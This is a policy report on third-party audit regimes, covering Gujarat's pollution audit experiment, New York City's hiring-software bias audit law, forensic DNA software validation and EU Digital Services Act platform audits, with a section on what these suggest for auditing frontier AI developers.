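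The board's habits probably explain this. When its inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent. An honest report was therefore much more likely to bring severe penalties for the worst polluters than for ordinary violators. In both groups, about three plants in ten submitted no audit despite the threat of closure, and the researchers suspect that especially dirty plants under the old rules were among them.

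Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, a figure based mostly on guesses about the harm that pollution does. They call the estimates far from definitive.

### Which change made auditors honest

The Gujarat experiment did not isolate the effect of changing who pays the auditor. The researchers introduced random assignment of auditors, payment from a common fund and repeat measurements together, and had too few plants to test each alone. The results therefore don't prove that paying auditors from a common fund would be enough.

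The evidence on the other parts is weaker. Reported pollution at treated plants had drifted downwards until pay for accuracy began, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. This is consistent with the bonus working, but every treated auditor became eligible at the same time, so it is a before-and-after comparison. Late in the second year, the researchers sent staff to repeat measurements at plants under the old rules. Auditors whose work there had recently been checked became more accurate, which suggests that the risk of a repeat visit improves accuracy by itself.

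An illustrative calculation shows how the parts could depend on each other. An auditor who finds a plant over the limit gains by shading the report when:

*chance of losing the client × value of future fees > chance of being caught × penalty*

Suppose an honest report has a 60 per cent chance of losing the auditor a client worth 100,000 rupees in future fees, and a shaded report has a 2 per cent chance of being discovered, which would cost the auditor 200,000 rupees in lost work. These numbers, and the changes to them in the table, are invented.

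| Rules (illustrative figures, rupees) | Expected gain from shading | Expected cost of shading | Does shading pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 60% × 100,000 = 60,000 | 2% × 200,000 = 4,000 | Yes |
| Random assignment alone | 10% × 100,000 = 10,000 | 2% × 200,000 = 4,000 | Yes |
| Repeat measurement alone | 60% × 100,000 = 60,000 | 20% × 200,000 = 40,000 | Yes |
| Random assignment and repeat measurement | 10% × 100,000 = 10,000 | 20% × 200,000 = 40,000 | No |
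| All four changes | 10% × 50,000 = 5,000 | 20% × 400,000 = 80,000 | No |

Random assignment lowers the chance of losing the client, since the plant cannot dismiss its auditor. The table still puts that chance at 10 per cent because the auditor may want work from plants that choose their own auditors and have heard that it is strict. Repeat measurement raises the chance of being caught. Pooled payment reduces the value of the fees that the plant controls, and a higher fee also gives the auditor more to lose if the board strikes it off. Pay for accuracy adds to the penalty. In the real scheme, an auditor that dropped from the best half to the worst quarter was paid 17,500 rupees less for every audit.

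In this example, repeat measurement alone would be enough if the penalty were larger. Duflo and colleagues doubt that it would have been enough in Gujarat, where a reputation for leniency would still have brought in clients. They also doubt that a higher fee alone would have helped, because an auditor whom nobody checked could keep the extra money or give some of it back to the plant.

The formula leaves out the temptation to save money by not doing the work. The researchers estimate that an auditor who began taking real samples spent about 26,000 rupees more on travel and laboratory work, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. On average, an auditor who had previously invented the readings was slightly worse off after starting to take real ones, at least until the accuracy bonus.

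### More inspections from the regulator

Compliance rose only slightly when the board sent more of its own inspectors, which might seem a simpler remedy for false audit reports than reforming the auditors. The same team tested this in Gujarat while the audit experiment was under way. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random.

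The researchers attribute the weak effect of the extra visits to poor targeting. These visits were assigned at random and found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose. Officials concentrated their inspections on the plants they expected to be dirtiest, which could receive ten a year, while half the plants received less than one. In simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, inspections that the board assigned cut pollution by three times as much as the same number assigned at random. That ratio depends on the model, but the weak effect of the extra visits was measured in the experiment.

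Random checking thus worked well as a check on auditors but poorly as a way to find polluters. This may be because an auditor who invents readings can be exposed at any of its plants, whereas a random visit to a plant achieves little if only the few worst offenders face real punishment. The researchers add that the board's information about pollution was poor, so better monitoring would still reduce emissions. Honest audits could provide some of that monitoring.

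### What India adopted

3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the audit study, reports that the board's leadership approved random assignment, a predetermined fee and repeat checks by academic auditors in 2012, and that it put them into practice in January 2015. In *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, credits the reform to the experiment.

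India's national audit rules of 2025 address some of these problems. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes random selection of auditors and a ban on auditing projects with which they have financial, professional or family links. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not address the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid, and leave fees to any guidelines the central government may issue. The experiment was also too short to show whether its gains endure. Duflo and colleagues warn that the staff who repeat the measurements could eventually collude with auditors.

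### Could the same rules work for frontier AI?

Duflo and colleagues believe that every third-party audit market has this conflict of interest, including credit ratings, but caution that their results may not hold in other sectors. A frontier developer that selects and pays its assessor gives it the same temptation to report falsely that a dye works in Surat gives its auditor. How often AI assessors do so is unknown, and Gujarat's rate of false reports is no guide, because audits there sold for less than they cost to do.

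The first obstacle to copying Gujarat's remedies in AI is the small number of developers and qualified assessors. Gujarat had 473 plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms, so an auditor could lose any one client and survive. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and few outsiders have the skill and security clearance to examine them. An assessor that depends on fees may get a large part of its income from one developer, so losing that client would hurt it more. Random assignment would also give little protection with, say, three assessors and five developers, because each developer would soon meet the same assessor again. Researchers couldn't learn much from a randomised trial with five companies either.

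Assessors also need time to learn how a developer works. For complex audits, such as those of company accounts, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. However, factory audit teams that already knew a site tended to list fewer violations. One advantage of a small market is that a well-known assessor has a reputation to protect. The economists accept that market concentration can improve auditors' incentives, but they read recent American history as showing that concentration does not keep reporting reliable without oversight.

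Repeat measurement would be harder to apply to AI audits. The engineering colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, at the same outlets, and compared the readings with a legal limit. Two competent teams that test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may get different results because one wrote better prompts, gave the model better tools or spent another month on it, and neither result is the true reading. If regulators paid assessors for agreeing with a second team, the payments might reward assessors for guessing what that team would conclude.

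Parts of an AI audit can still be repeated. A second assessor could rerun a fixed test on the same version of a model, or check the records behind a finding of procedural compliance. On substantive adequacy, it could only offer another expert judgement. The Gujarat remedies therefore work better against false audit opinions than against narrow ones. Even an auditor with perfect incentives would have reported nothing about a chemical missing from the list of pollutants.

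The last obstacle is that a regulator of frontier AI would have no agreed limit to enforce. Pollution fell in Gujarat because the board could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it fell where the board was likely to do so. Publishing audit reports might partly take the place of penalties if customers, investors or a company's own directors acted on them, although the experiment did not test this. Without such pressure, a developer with an honest but unfavourable report would be like a Gujarat plant slightly over the limit, where honest auditing left pollution almost unchanged.

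## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Hiring software prompted an early dispute over what an AI audit had covered, and later the first law requiring companies to buy such audits. Critics objected to an audit advertised by the recruitment company HireVue. HireVue had commissioned it from O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the firm of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and announced the result in January 2021. ORCAA had examined a ready-made assessment for early-career applicants, but HireVue presented the result as a finding that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias.

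Critics called HireVue's announcement misleading because it seemed to apply to the company's whole business, while the audit covered only one part. Outsiders could not easily settle the matter because HireVue required anyone who read the audit to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to hire and promote people. It specifies what the auditor must calculate and requires the company to publish the result, rather than leaving those choices to the company. The city council passed the law in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023.

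### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" for jobs in the city. Such a tool uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, a ranking or another simple output, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), which enforces the law, defines this phrase narrowly in its rules. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

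*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, points out that two employers can use the same software from the same vendor, yet only one needs an audit if the other gives the score no more weight than the interview. Each employer decides for itself how much weight it gives the score, and the law offers job seekers no formal way to challenge that decision.

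An employer with a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it no more than a year before using it. The rules, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, define this auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment". They exclude anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or who has a financial interest in either. But the auditor needs no licence, and the employer may choose and pay the auditor, the same arrangement under which auditors in Gujarat reported false readings.

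The employer then posts a summary of the results on its website. The summary gives the rates for each group, the number of applicants in each category and, as the National Law Review explains, the number the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool. It does not have to send the report to the department, and there is no public register of the reports. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, though the law does not specify whether violations are counted by tool, job advertisement or applicant.

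The law sets no standard that audit results must meet, so an employer may keep using a tool however poor its published results. It also gives no guidance on how to fix the tool. Its drafters expected publicity to lead applicants to avoid unfair employers, and employers to press vendors for fairer software.

### The impact ratio and pooled data

The figure at the centre of every report is the impact ratio:

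*impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group*

The selection rate is the share of a group that moves on to the next stage of hiring. If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median. A ratio of 1.0 between two groups' rates means that the groups do equally well. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is grounds for further investigation of possible discrimination. A higher ratio does not protect an employer from a lawsuit, and Local Law 144 does not mention the threshold.

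Auditors calculate the ratio for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, such as Hispanic women. The law does not cover age, disability or religion. Auditors may also omit a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, because a ratio based on so few people is unreliable.

The ratio also depends on which employers' applicants are counted. Suppose employers A and B use the same tool, and each receives applications from 100 men and 100 women. The numbers below are invented.

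| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 25 ÷ 50 = 0.50, against women |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 ÷ 40 = 0.50, against men |
| A and B pooled | 70 of 200 (35%) | 65 of 200 (32.5%) | 32.5 ÷ 35 = 0.93, against women |

Pooling data from several employers can hide disparities. Employers can each select one sex at half the rate of the other, far below the four-fifths threshold, while the pooled ratio of selection rates is close to 1.0. Pooling can also produce a disparity that no employer has. If one employer selects half the men and half the women from 80 male and 20 female applicants, and another selects a tenth of each from 20 men and 80 women, each has a ratio of 1.0, but the pooled ratio is 0.43.

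The city's rules let employers pool their data for an audit. The department's notice of the final rule explains that several employers using the same tool may rely on the same audit if they give the auditor any historical data they have. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on other employers' data alone. In one example in the rules, as American Legal Publishing prints them, a vendor gives an auditor selection records collected from several employers. Employers A and B could therefore both rely on a pooled audit that found a ratio of 0.93. Wright and colleagues read the rules as requiring each employer to publish its own report, but a separate report based on the pooled data would show the same ratio.

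Pooling data across employers has a reasonable purpose, since a company that hired eight people last year can't produce a meaningful ratio. The pooled figure also describes how a tool has performed on average across its customers. If there is still too little historical data, the auditor may use test data, according to the law firm Seyfarth, and the summary must then describe how the test data were generated. But an applicant wants to know how the tool performs at the employer they are applying to. The rules could have served both purposes by requiring large employers to publish their own ratios beside the pooled one.

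### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Between late October and early November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits as a job seeker would. Wright and colleagues gave them up to 30 minutes per employer to search its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The students found audits from 18 of the 391 employers, notices to candidates from 13, and both from 11. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, they found 14 audits and 12 notices.

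The sample skewed towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it represents warehouses and restaurants poorly. It also drew on a list that included employers already known to have posted audits, which if anything raised the count. A volunteer-run tracker still listed only 25 companies a year later, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

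The researchers do not call these figures mass disobedience, because an employer may have posted no audit for any of several reasons. It may have no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may be waiting for an auditor, may have put the report where nobody finds it, or may be hiding an audit. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, a condition the researchers named "null compliance". When Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation that worked on the study, emailed the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

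The published impact ratios were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 below 0.8. They came from 18 audits but only 13 different reports, because some employers had posted the same one. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because reports contained about 30 ratios on average and a single ratio below 0.8 breaks the rule. Still, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the students began their search, one employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

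Employers had a motive for hiding bad results. The fines for a year of non-compliance come to at most $547,500, if the city counts one violation a day. A federal discrimination case can cost much more, and the published table would give the other side evidence. No federal body has promised not to pursue employers that publish voluntarily. A lawyer could therefore reasonably advise a client with a ratio of 0.6 not to publish, while a client with 0.95 has little to lose by publishing. Nearly every tool in the public record would then look fair, even if every auditor had calculated honestly. The study cannot prove that this happened. It also considers mismeasurement and the possibility, which it treats as unlikely, that the tools really are that fair.

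None of the audit reports explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the information the law requires companies to disclose.

### What the auditors described

The companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), covers what happened before a report was posted. It draws on interviews with 16 auditors, lawyers and other practitioners between July and December 2023. Most liked the law's intentions but thought it was ineffective. Those who had followed its drafting blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers for the narrow definition of a covered tool. In public comments on the draft rules, civil society groups had called for removing the phrase "substantially assist", and industry had asked to keep it.

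The interviewees disagreed about what makes an auditor independent. Some thought auditors should only test and report, and two of them refused to call themselves auditors because they also gave advice. Others saw no conflict in helping a client improve the system they were testing, and one said that working closely with clients led to better audits. Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some companies had done early audits in-house, on the theory that another department was independent enough. Two interviewees pointed out that US law forbids financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

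Auditors also struggled to get data. The law places duties only on the employer, but the vendor usually holds the records and the model. One auditor described having to be aggressive with vendors, and others ran into non-disclosure agreements between vendor and client. The rules offer little guidance on sampling, and the same auditor said that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor said they would never do this, though there was no second auditor to check.

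Some of the demographic data needed for the audits did not exist. The rules prohibit auditors from guessing applicants' sex or race, but interviewees reported that the practice persisted, often by inference from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the national population is roughly half male and half female. An impact ratio based on such a guess looks the same as one based on real records.

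The evidence comes from only 16 people, most of whom sell audits or related services, and not every auditor with a published report agreed to take part. Their criticisms are still credible, because they describe defects in their own product. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, finds the same gap in the text of the rules, which specify what auditors must report but largely let them decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

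### The state's review of the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's public helpline, about hiring tools. Of their calls, 75 per cent never reached the department, and the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The department had received very few complaints and had not asked why. Rejected applicants would rarely have known enough to complain, since they would have had to know that the employer used a tool, that it gave the tool's output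 decisive weight and that no audit had taken place.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells such audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which has the expertise the department lacked.

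The Comptroller repeated the department's work, much as engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the work of pollution auditors, and in both cases the results differed widely. The comparison is limited because a chimney reading has a true value, while the 17 findings are potential violations that nobody has yet confirmed. The findings are still troubling because these companies were among the few that had published anything.

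The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than answer complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer review of the audits, checks on whether employers renew them each year, and interviews and demonstrations of the software where appropriate. It refused to study why complaints are so rare, to look for violations that nobody has reported, or to fully investigate the 17 that the Comptroller had found.

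These promises, made by January 2026, change how the department handles the cases that reach it, but not the law itself. Most employers that have decided the law does not cover them will still not hear from the department. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to start its own investigations, but the Comptroller's office found that it has this power and rarely uses it. If the Comptroller is right, the city could begin to reduce null compliance without a new law by asking silent employers which tools they use.

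### A vague standard for DNA software

The New York rules specify the calculations precisely but are vague about who must do them. A study of forensic software examines the opposite case, where it is clear who must test but the standard is vague about how. Probabilistic genotyping software helps police laboratories interpret DNA samples, including mixtures from several people. It calculates how much better the evidence fits the hypothesis that a suspect contributed to the sample than the hypothesis that only unknown people did. Before using the software on real cases, a laboratory must test how well it works in that laboratory, for instance on samples with four contributors or very little DNA. ASB 018, a standard that a board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published in 2020, covers how to do this.

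Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, compared five laboratories' public test reports with the standard and judged that all five could count as compliant, but that all five fell short of what the standard was meant to achieve. Under the standard, laboratories are meant to restrict their use of the software wherever tests reveal failures. In their reports, the laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. They mostly tested the program and neglected the people and equipment around it, although an analyst's estimate of the number of contributors strongly affects the result. They also left out details that an outsider would need to verify their claims.

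The researchers trace this to the standard's wording, which leaves key terms undefined and asks laboratories to "address" or "consider" matters that they ought to test. A laboratory can meet a requirement to "consider" something by writing one sentence about it.

Judges rely on these reports. One federal court treated a program's compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit its results. In two other cases, courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the limits that the laboratory's own tests had established. A laboratory can therefore cite its compliance without setting any limits, and setting them gives the defence grounds to challenge its results. This is a clearer case of audit-washing than anything in New York, where few people could find the audits and so few could be misled by them.

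The study examined only five reports and did not observe the laboratories at work. The laboratories were also assessing software they wanted to use themselves. But an outside auditor applying the same standard could honestly have reached the same conclusion, because the defect is in the criteria. A frontier developer's safety framework would have the same defect if it committed the company only to "consider" stronger safeguards for a dangerous model, because an auditor could confirm compliance from the minutes of a single meeting.

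### What defenders of the law can answer

One interviewee compared the New York law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the later ones can be better. Some evidence supports this. The law created paid work for auditors, who until then had no standard product to sell, and practitioners have set out more demanding methods in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to automate the required tests. They offer the problems they had with the data, the metrics and the groups covered as lessons for other cities and states.

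Growth in the audit trade may not help job applicants, however. Two interviewees told Groves and colleagues that preparing companies for audits and advising them on responsible AI paid better than helping them to conduct the audit. An auditor who hopes to sell a company advice afterwards has a reason to be lenient, much like the factory auditors who found fewer violations when the supplier paid them. Groves and colleagues therefore want standards for auditors and a body to oversee them, as auditors of company accounts have. Without these, having more audit firms may only make it easier for clients to find a lenient one.

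Publication has worked better. Factory audits mostly stayed with the client, whereas anyone who finds a New York audit can download it. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, and researchers at Cornell collected the reports, and the department took from their lists the 32 companies that it reviewed so badly. The Comptroller could then repeat the review and expose its failings. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later analysed the published reports together in *Auditing the Audits*. None of this would have been possible if the reports had been behind a non-disclosure agreement, as HireVue's was. But outsiders can examine only the audits that employers choose to post, so they have the least evidence where the results were worst.

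Publication may also have changed some employers' conduct. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work this way, by making employers consider what their software does and whether they need it. Whether applicants benefited is unknown, because the recruiters who replace the software, whom no law requires to be audited, may be more biased than it was.

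Defenders can also argue that the audits are sound and that the faults lie in the law's scope and enforcement. Much of the evidence supports this view. Nobody has shown that auditors in New York systematically falsified ratios, and the most common failure was that employers published no audit. Wright and colleagues propose remedies that would leave the audit largely intact. The law could cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer claims to give it, and employers could file reports in a standard format in one public place. A minimum acceptable ratio would attach a consequence to a bad result, and protecting companies that publish from lawsuits would reduce the incentive to hide one. Groves and colleagues would also place duties on vendors, though a city can hardly do this when the vendors are based elsewhere.

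These changes would make many more audits visible. Auditors could still guess applicants' race from their names, and job seekers still would not learn from the audits whether a tool picks people who can do the job. Under the present pooling rule, employer A could comply with all the changes and still publish a ratio of 0.93.

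## Yearly audits of large online platforms in the European Union

European Union law avoids two of the weaknesses in New York's. Officials decide which companies need an audit, so companies can't exempt themselves, and a regulator receives every report. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services across the EU and puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users there. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates and supervises these services. It designated 17 platforms and two search engines in 2023 and six more platforms in 2024, according to *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) by KPMG, an accounting firm that audits some of the platforms.

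### What Article 37 requires

Article 37 of the DSA, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires each of these companies to have an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the DSA, which range from providing a working contact address to assessing the risks that its service poses to society, and whether it has followed any codes of conduct it has signed. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises, answer questions and not influence the result.

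The company still chooses and pays its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did, but Article 37 limits their other dealings. The audit firm may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any in the next 12. Its fee may not depend on the result. It may audit the same company for up to ten years in a row, whereas Gujarat's rules allowed three.

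The auditor gives one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. With either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company must write an implementation report within a month. It may refuse a recommendation, but it must justify the refusal and describe any alternative measures. It must publish the audit report and the implementation report, after removing confidential information.

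### A high but not absolute level of assurance

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to reach their conclusions with a reasonable level of assurance, which it defines as "a high but not absolute level of assurance" based on sufficient and appropriate evidence. Auditors should be highly confident that they have not missed an omission, misrepresentation or error in what the company supplied.

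The auditor first estimates three risks for each duty: that a service of this kind will break the rule, that the company's own controls will miss the problem, and that the auditor will miss it too. These estimates determine how much evidence the auditor needs. The auditor then tests the company's internal controls for every duty. If it has reasonable doubts about the information it has received, it must also test directly whether the company meets the duty, including by testing algorithms.

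Reasonable assurance describes how sure the auditor is of a claim, which may itself be modest. The regulation tells auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks that the company uses to monitor its own compliance. For example, the DSA requires platforms to handle users' complaints without undue delay. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports, based on Facebook's audit report, that the company defines this as 72 hours. An auditor could become almost certain that Facebook answers within 72 hours without asking whether the law requires it to be faster. An auditor with remarks about a company's benchmark can choose "positive with comments", but the company still counts as compliant.

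At least one auditor used a looser definition of reasonable assurance than the Commission's. FTI Consulting audited X, formerly Twitter, and wrote in its public report, X's *Independent Audit* (2024), that in the absence of any other definition it took reasonable assurance to mean "a level of comfort short of a guarantee" that is adequate given the likely benefits. The EU's official journal had published the Commission's definition six weeks before FTI began work.

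### Two rounds of opinions

The first 19 services published their audits in November and December 2024. Deloitte, EY and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, audited 17 of them. EY's clients included Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat and Google Search, KPMG's included TikTok and AliExpress, and Deloitte's included LinkedIn and Booking.com. FTI audited X, and a smaller firm called Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Many of the big firms already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*.

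In the first round, 84 per cent of services received a negative overall opinion. In the second, at the end of 2025, 19 of 23 did. Under the regulation, a single negative conclusion on any duty makes the overall opinion negative, so the conclusions on individual duties better show how severe the auditors were. In the first round, KPMG counted 72 per cent of these as positive, 17 per cent as positive with comments and 11 per cent as negative. In the second round, the shares were 79, 15 and 6 per cent. These shares exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion.

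Auditors most often found fault where they could check a date or check for a missing entry. The table gives KPMG's rounded figures for five duties in the second round.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users promptly what was decided about content they reported | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Publishing a yearly report on content moderation | 43% | 30% | 22% | 4% |
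| Avoiding deceptive design | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| Assessing systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reducing systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors' negative conclusions on platforms' yearly reports are useful to outsiders. Zornetta (2026) notes in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that critics have often questioned whether the data that platforms publish about themselves are complete. Auditors can compare these data with the company's internal records, and in some cases the two did not match.

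The fall in negative conclusions from 11 to 6 per cent is harder to interpret. Platforms may have fixed what auditors criticised, which is how defenders of factory audits explain their own declining counts. The fall may also reflect the four services added in the second round and X's change of auditor. A paying client does not always get a friendly result, since Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first round and the highest share in the second, apparently from the same auditor. KPMG's count may exaggerate Wikipedia's change, because Wikipedia's auditor judged whole articles of the law and KPMG applied each verdict to every duty in the article.

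### Duties that auditors left to the platforms to define

The vaguest duties are in Articles 34 and 35, which require the largest services to assess the "systemic risks" they pose, for instance to fundamental rights, public debate and public health, and to take measures to reduce them. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports for these articles and found that auditors mostly checked whether the company had documented a process and connected each risk to some measure.

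One of his examples is the rule that a platform must assess the risks before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do these assessments. They did not say whether a particular launch should have triggered one, which would have required them to decide what counts as critical.

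EY agreed in its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, to give no opinions on legal interpretation, and it wrote that Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found that EY mostly copied its audit criteria from the text of the law and sometimes added Meta's own definitions. He found no place where EY called one of these definitions insufficient.

This may have led EY to miss a problem. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer users a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep users on this feed after they chose it, but EY did not mention this. If EY had first decided what a real choice requires, it would have had a reason to check whether the setting lasted.

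The audit reports also exclude much of what people worry about in recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see. In its YouTube report, EY gave neither an opinion "nor any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. It reasoned that algorithms may not always work as intended and may carry their programmers' biases. Holznagel considers these risks a reason to examine the algorithms. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements.

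The auditors have a reasonable defence, since nobody has settled how much risk to public debate a platform may create. KPMG calls the interpretation of Articles 34 and 35 subjective and says auditors need more guidance. Holznagel replies that auditors will differ, as lower courts do, and that their disagreements could help to settle what the law means. But platforms hire their auditors, whereas litigants cannot hire a judge, so a platform could choose the auditor whose interpretation suits it best.

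The Commission's regulation requires auditors to go beyond checking procedures and analyse whether measures against systemic risks are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Holznagel admits that the regulation's other provisions mostly direct auditors to examine how the company assessed its risks. The auditors therefore had some legal justification for a narrow approach, though not for leaving out effectiveness altogether.

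### No conclusion where the Commission was investigating

EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG reached none on six of TikTok's, because the Commission was already investigating the companies on these points. EY explained that the Commission might have significant contrary evidence that EY had not seen. It added that Meta had cooperated fully and imposed no limits on EY's work.

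The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had recommended this approach in a position paper. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel sees no legal basis for skipping duties under investigation. He considers an open investigation an outside warning sign, which under the regulation should lead auditors to test more.

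Article 37 allows an auditor who cannot reach an opinion to explain why, so the firms were not ignoring the law's text. But EY's reason could apply to any duty, because a regulator might always know something the auditor does not. By December 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed the practice, so auditors were free to continue it.

### X's auditors and the Commission's decision

X's first audit is the best test of how an auditor's conclusions compare with the regulator's, because FTI judged the duties that the Commission was investigating. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes breaches of transparency duties, including those concerning the paid blue checkmark and the public repository of advertisements. The third breach concerned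 researchers' access to data. The table compares these duties, and the systemic risk duties still under investigation, with FTI's findings of August 2024.

| Duty | FTI's findings | The Commission's position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding deceptive design | Insufficient controls and no established process for spotting deceptive designs | Breach, because the paid checkmark misleads users |
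| Keeping a public repository of advertisements | X complies, though users may find the search impractical | Breach, because the repository lacks transparency and reliable access |
| Giving researchers access to public data | Not mentioned in the summary of findings | Breach, because X put obstacles in researchers' way |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Negative on assessing how X's systems affect risks and on reducing them | Still under investigation |

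The auditor and the Commission both criticised X over deceptive design, but for different things. FTI objected that X lacked a process, and recommended staff education, user feedback and a step-by-step procedure. The Commission objected to the checkmark, which anyone could buy without X meaningfully verifying who they were, as SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) explains. The DSA does not require platforms to verify users, so the checkmark was a problem only because it led people to believe that X had done so. X could have followed FTI's advice and still kept selling the checkmark.

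The Commission had already told X its preliminary view on the same three duties on 12 July 2024, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission finds X in breach of the DSA*. FTI finished its report about six weeks later, so its criticism was not an independent discovery either.

That makes FTI's approval of X's advertising repository more surprising. FTI wrote that the repository contained the required information, including who paid for each advertisement and which groups it targeted. It suggested better search functions but did not treat their absence as a breach. The Commission found that essential data were missing and that users faced barriers to access. The duty was clear enough to audit, since auditors gave 22 per cent of services a negative conclusion on it in the first round. Still, the Commission's finding is a legal judgement, and the disagreement does not prove that FTI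 misreported what it saw.

FTI listed the duty on research data among those it audited, but its summary covers only requests from regulators and from researchers whom regulators have vetted. FTI described X as prepared for these requests, though none had yet arrived. The Commission was concerned with researchers who wanted to study public data on their own. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, they had lost independent access, and X's application procedures were full of obstacles.

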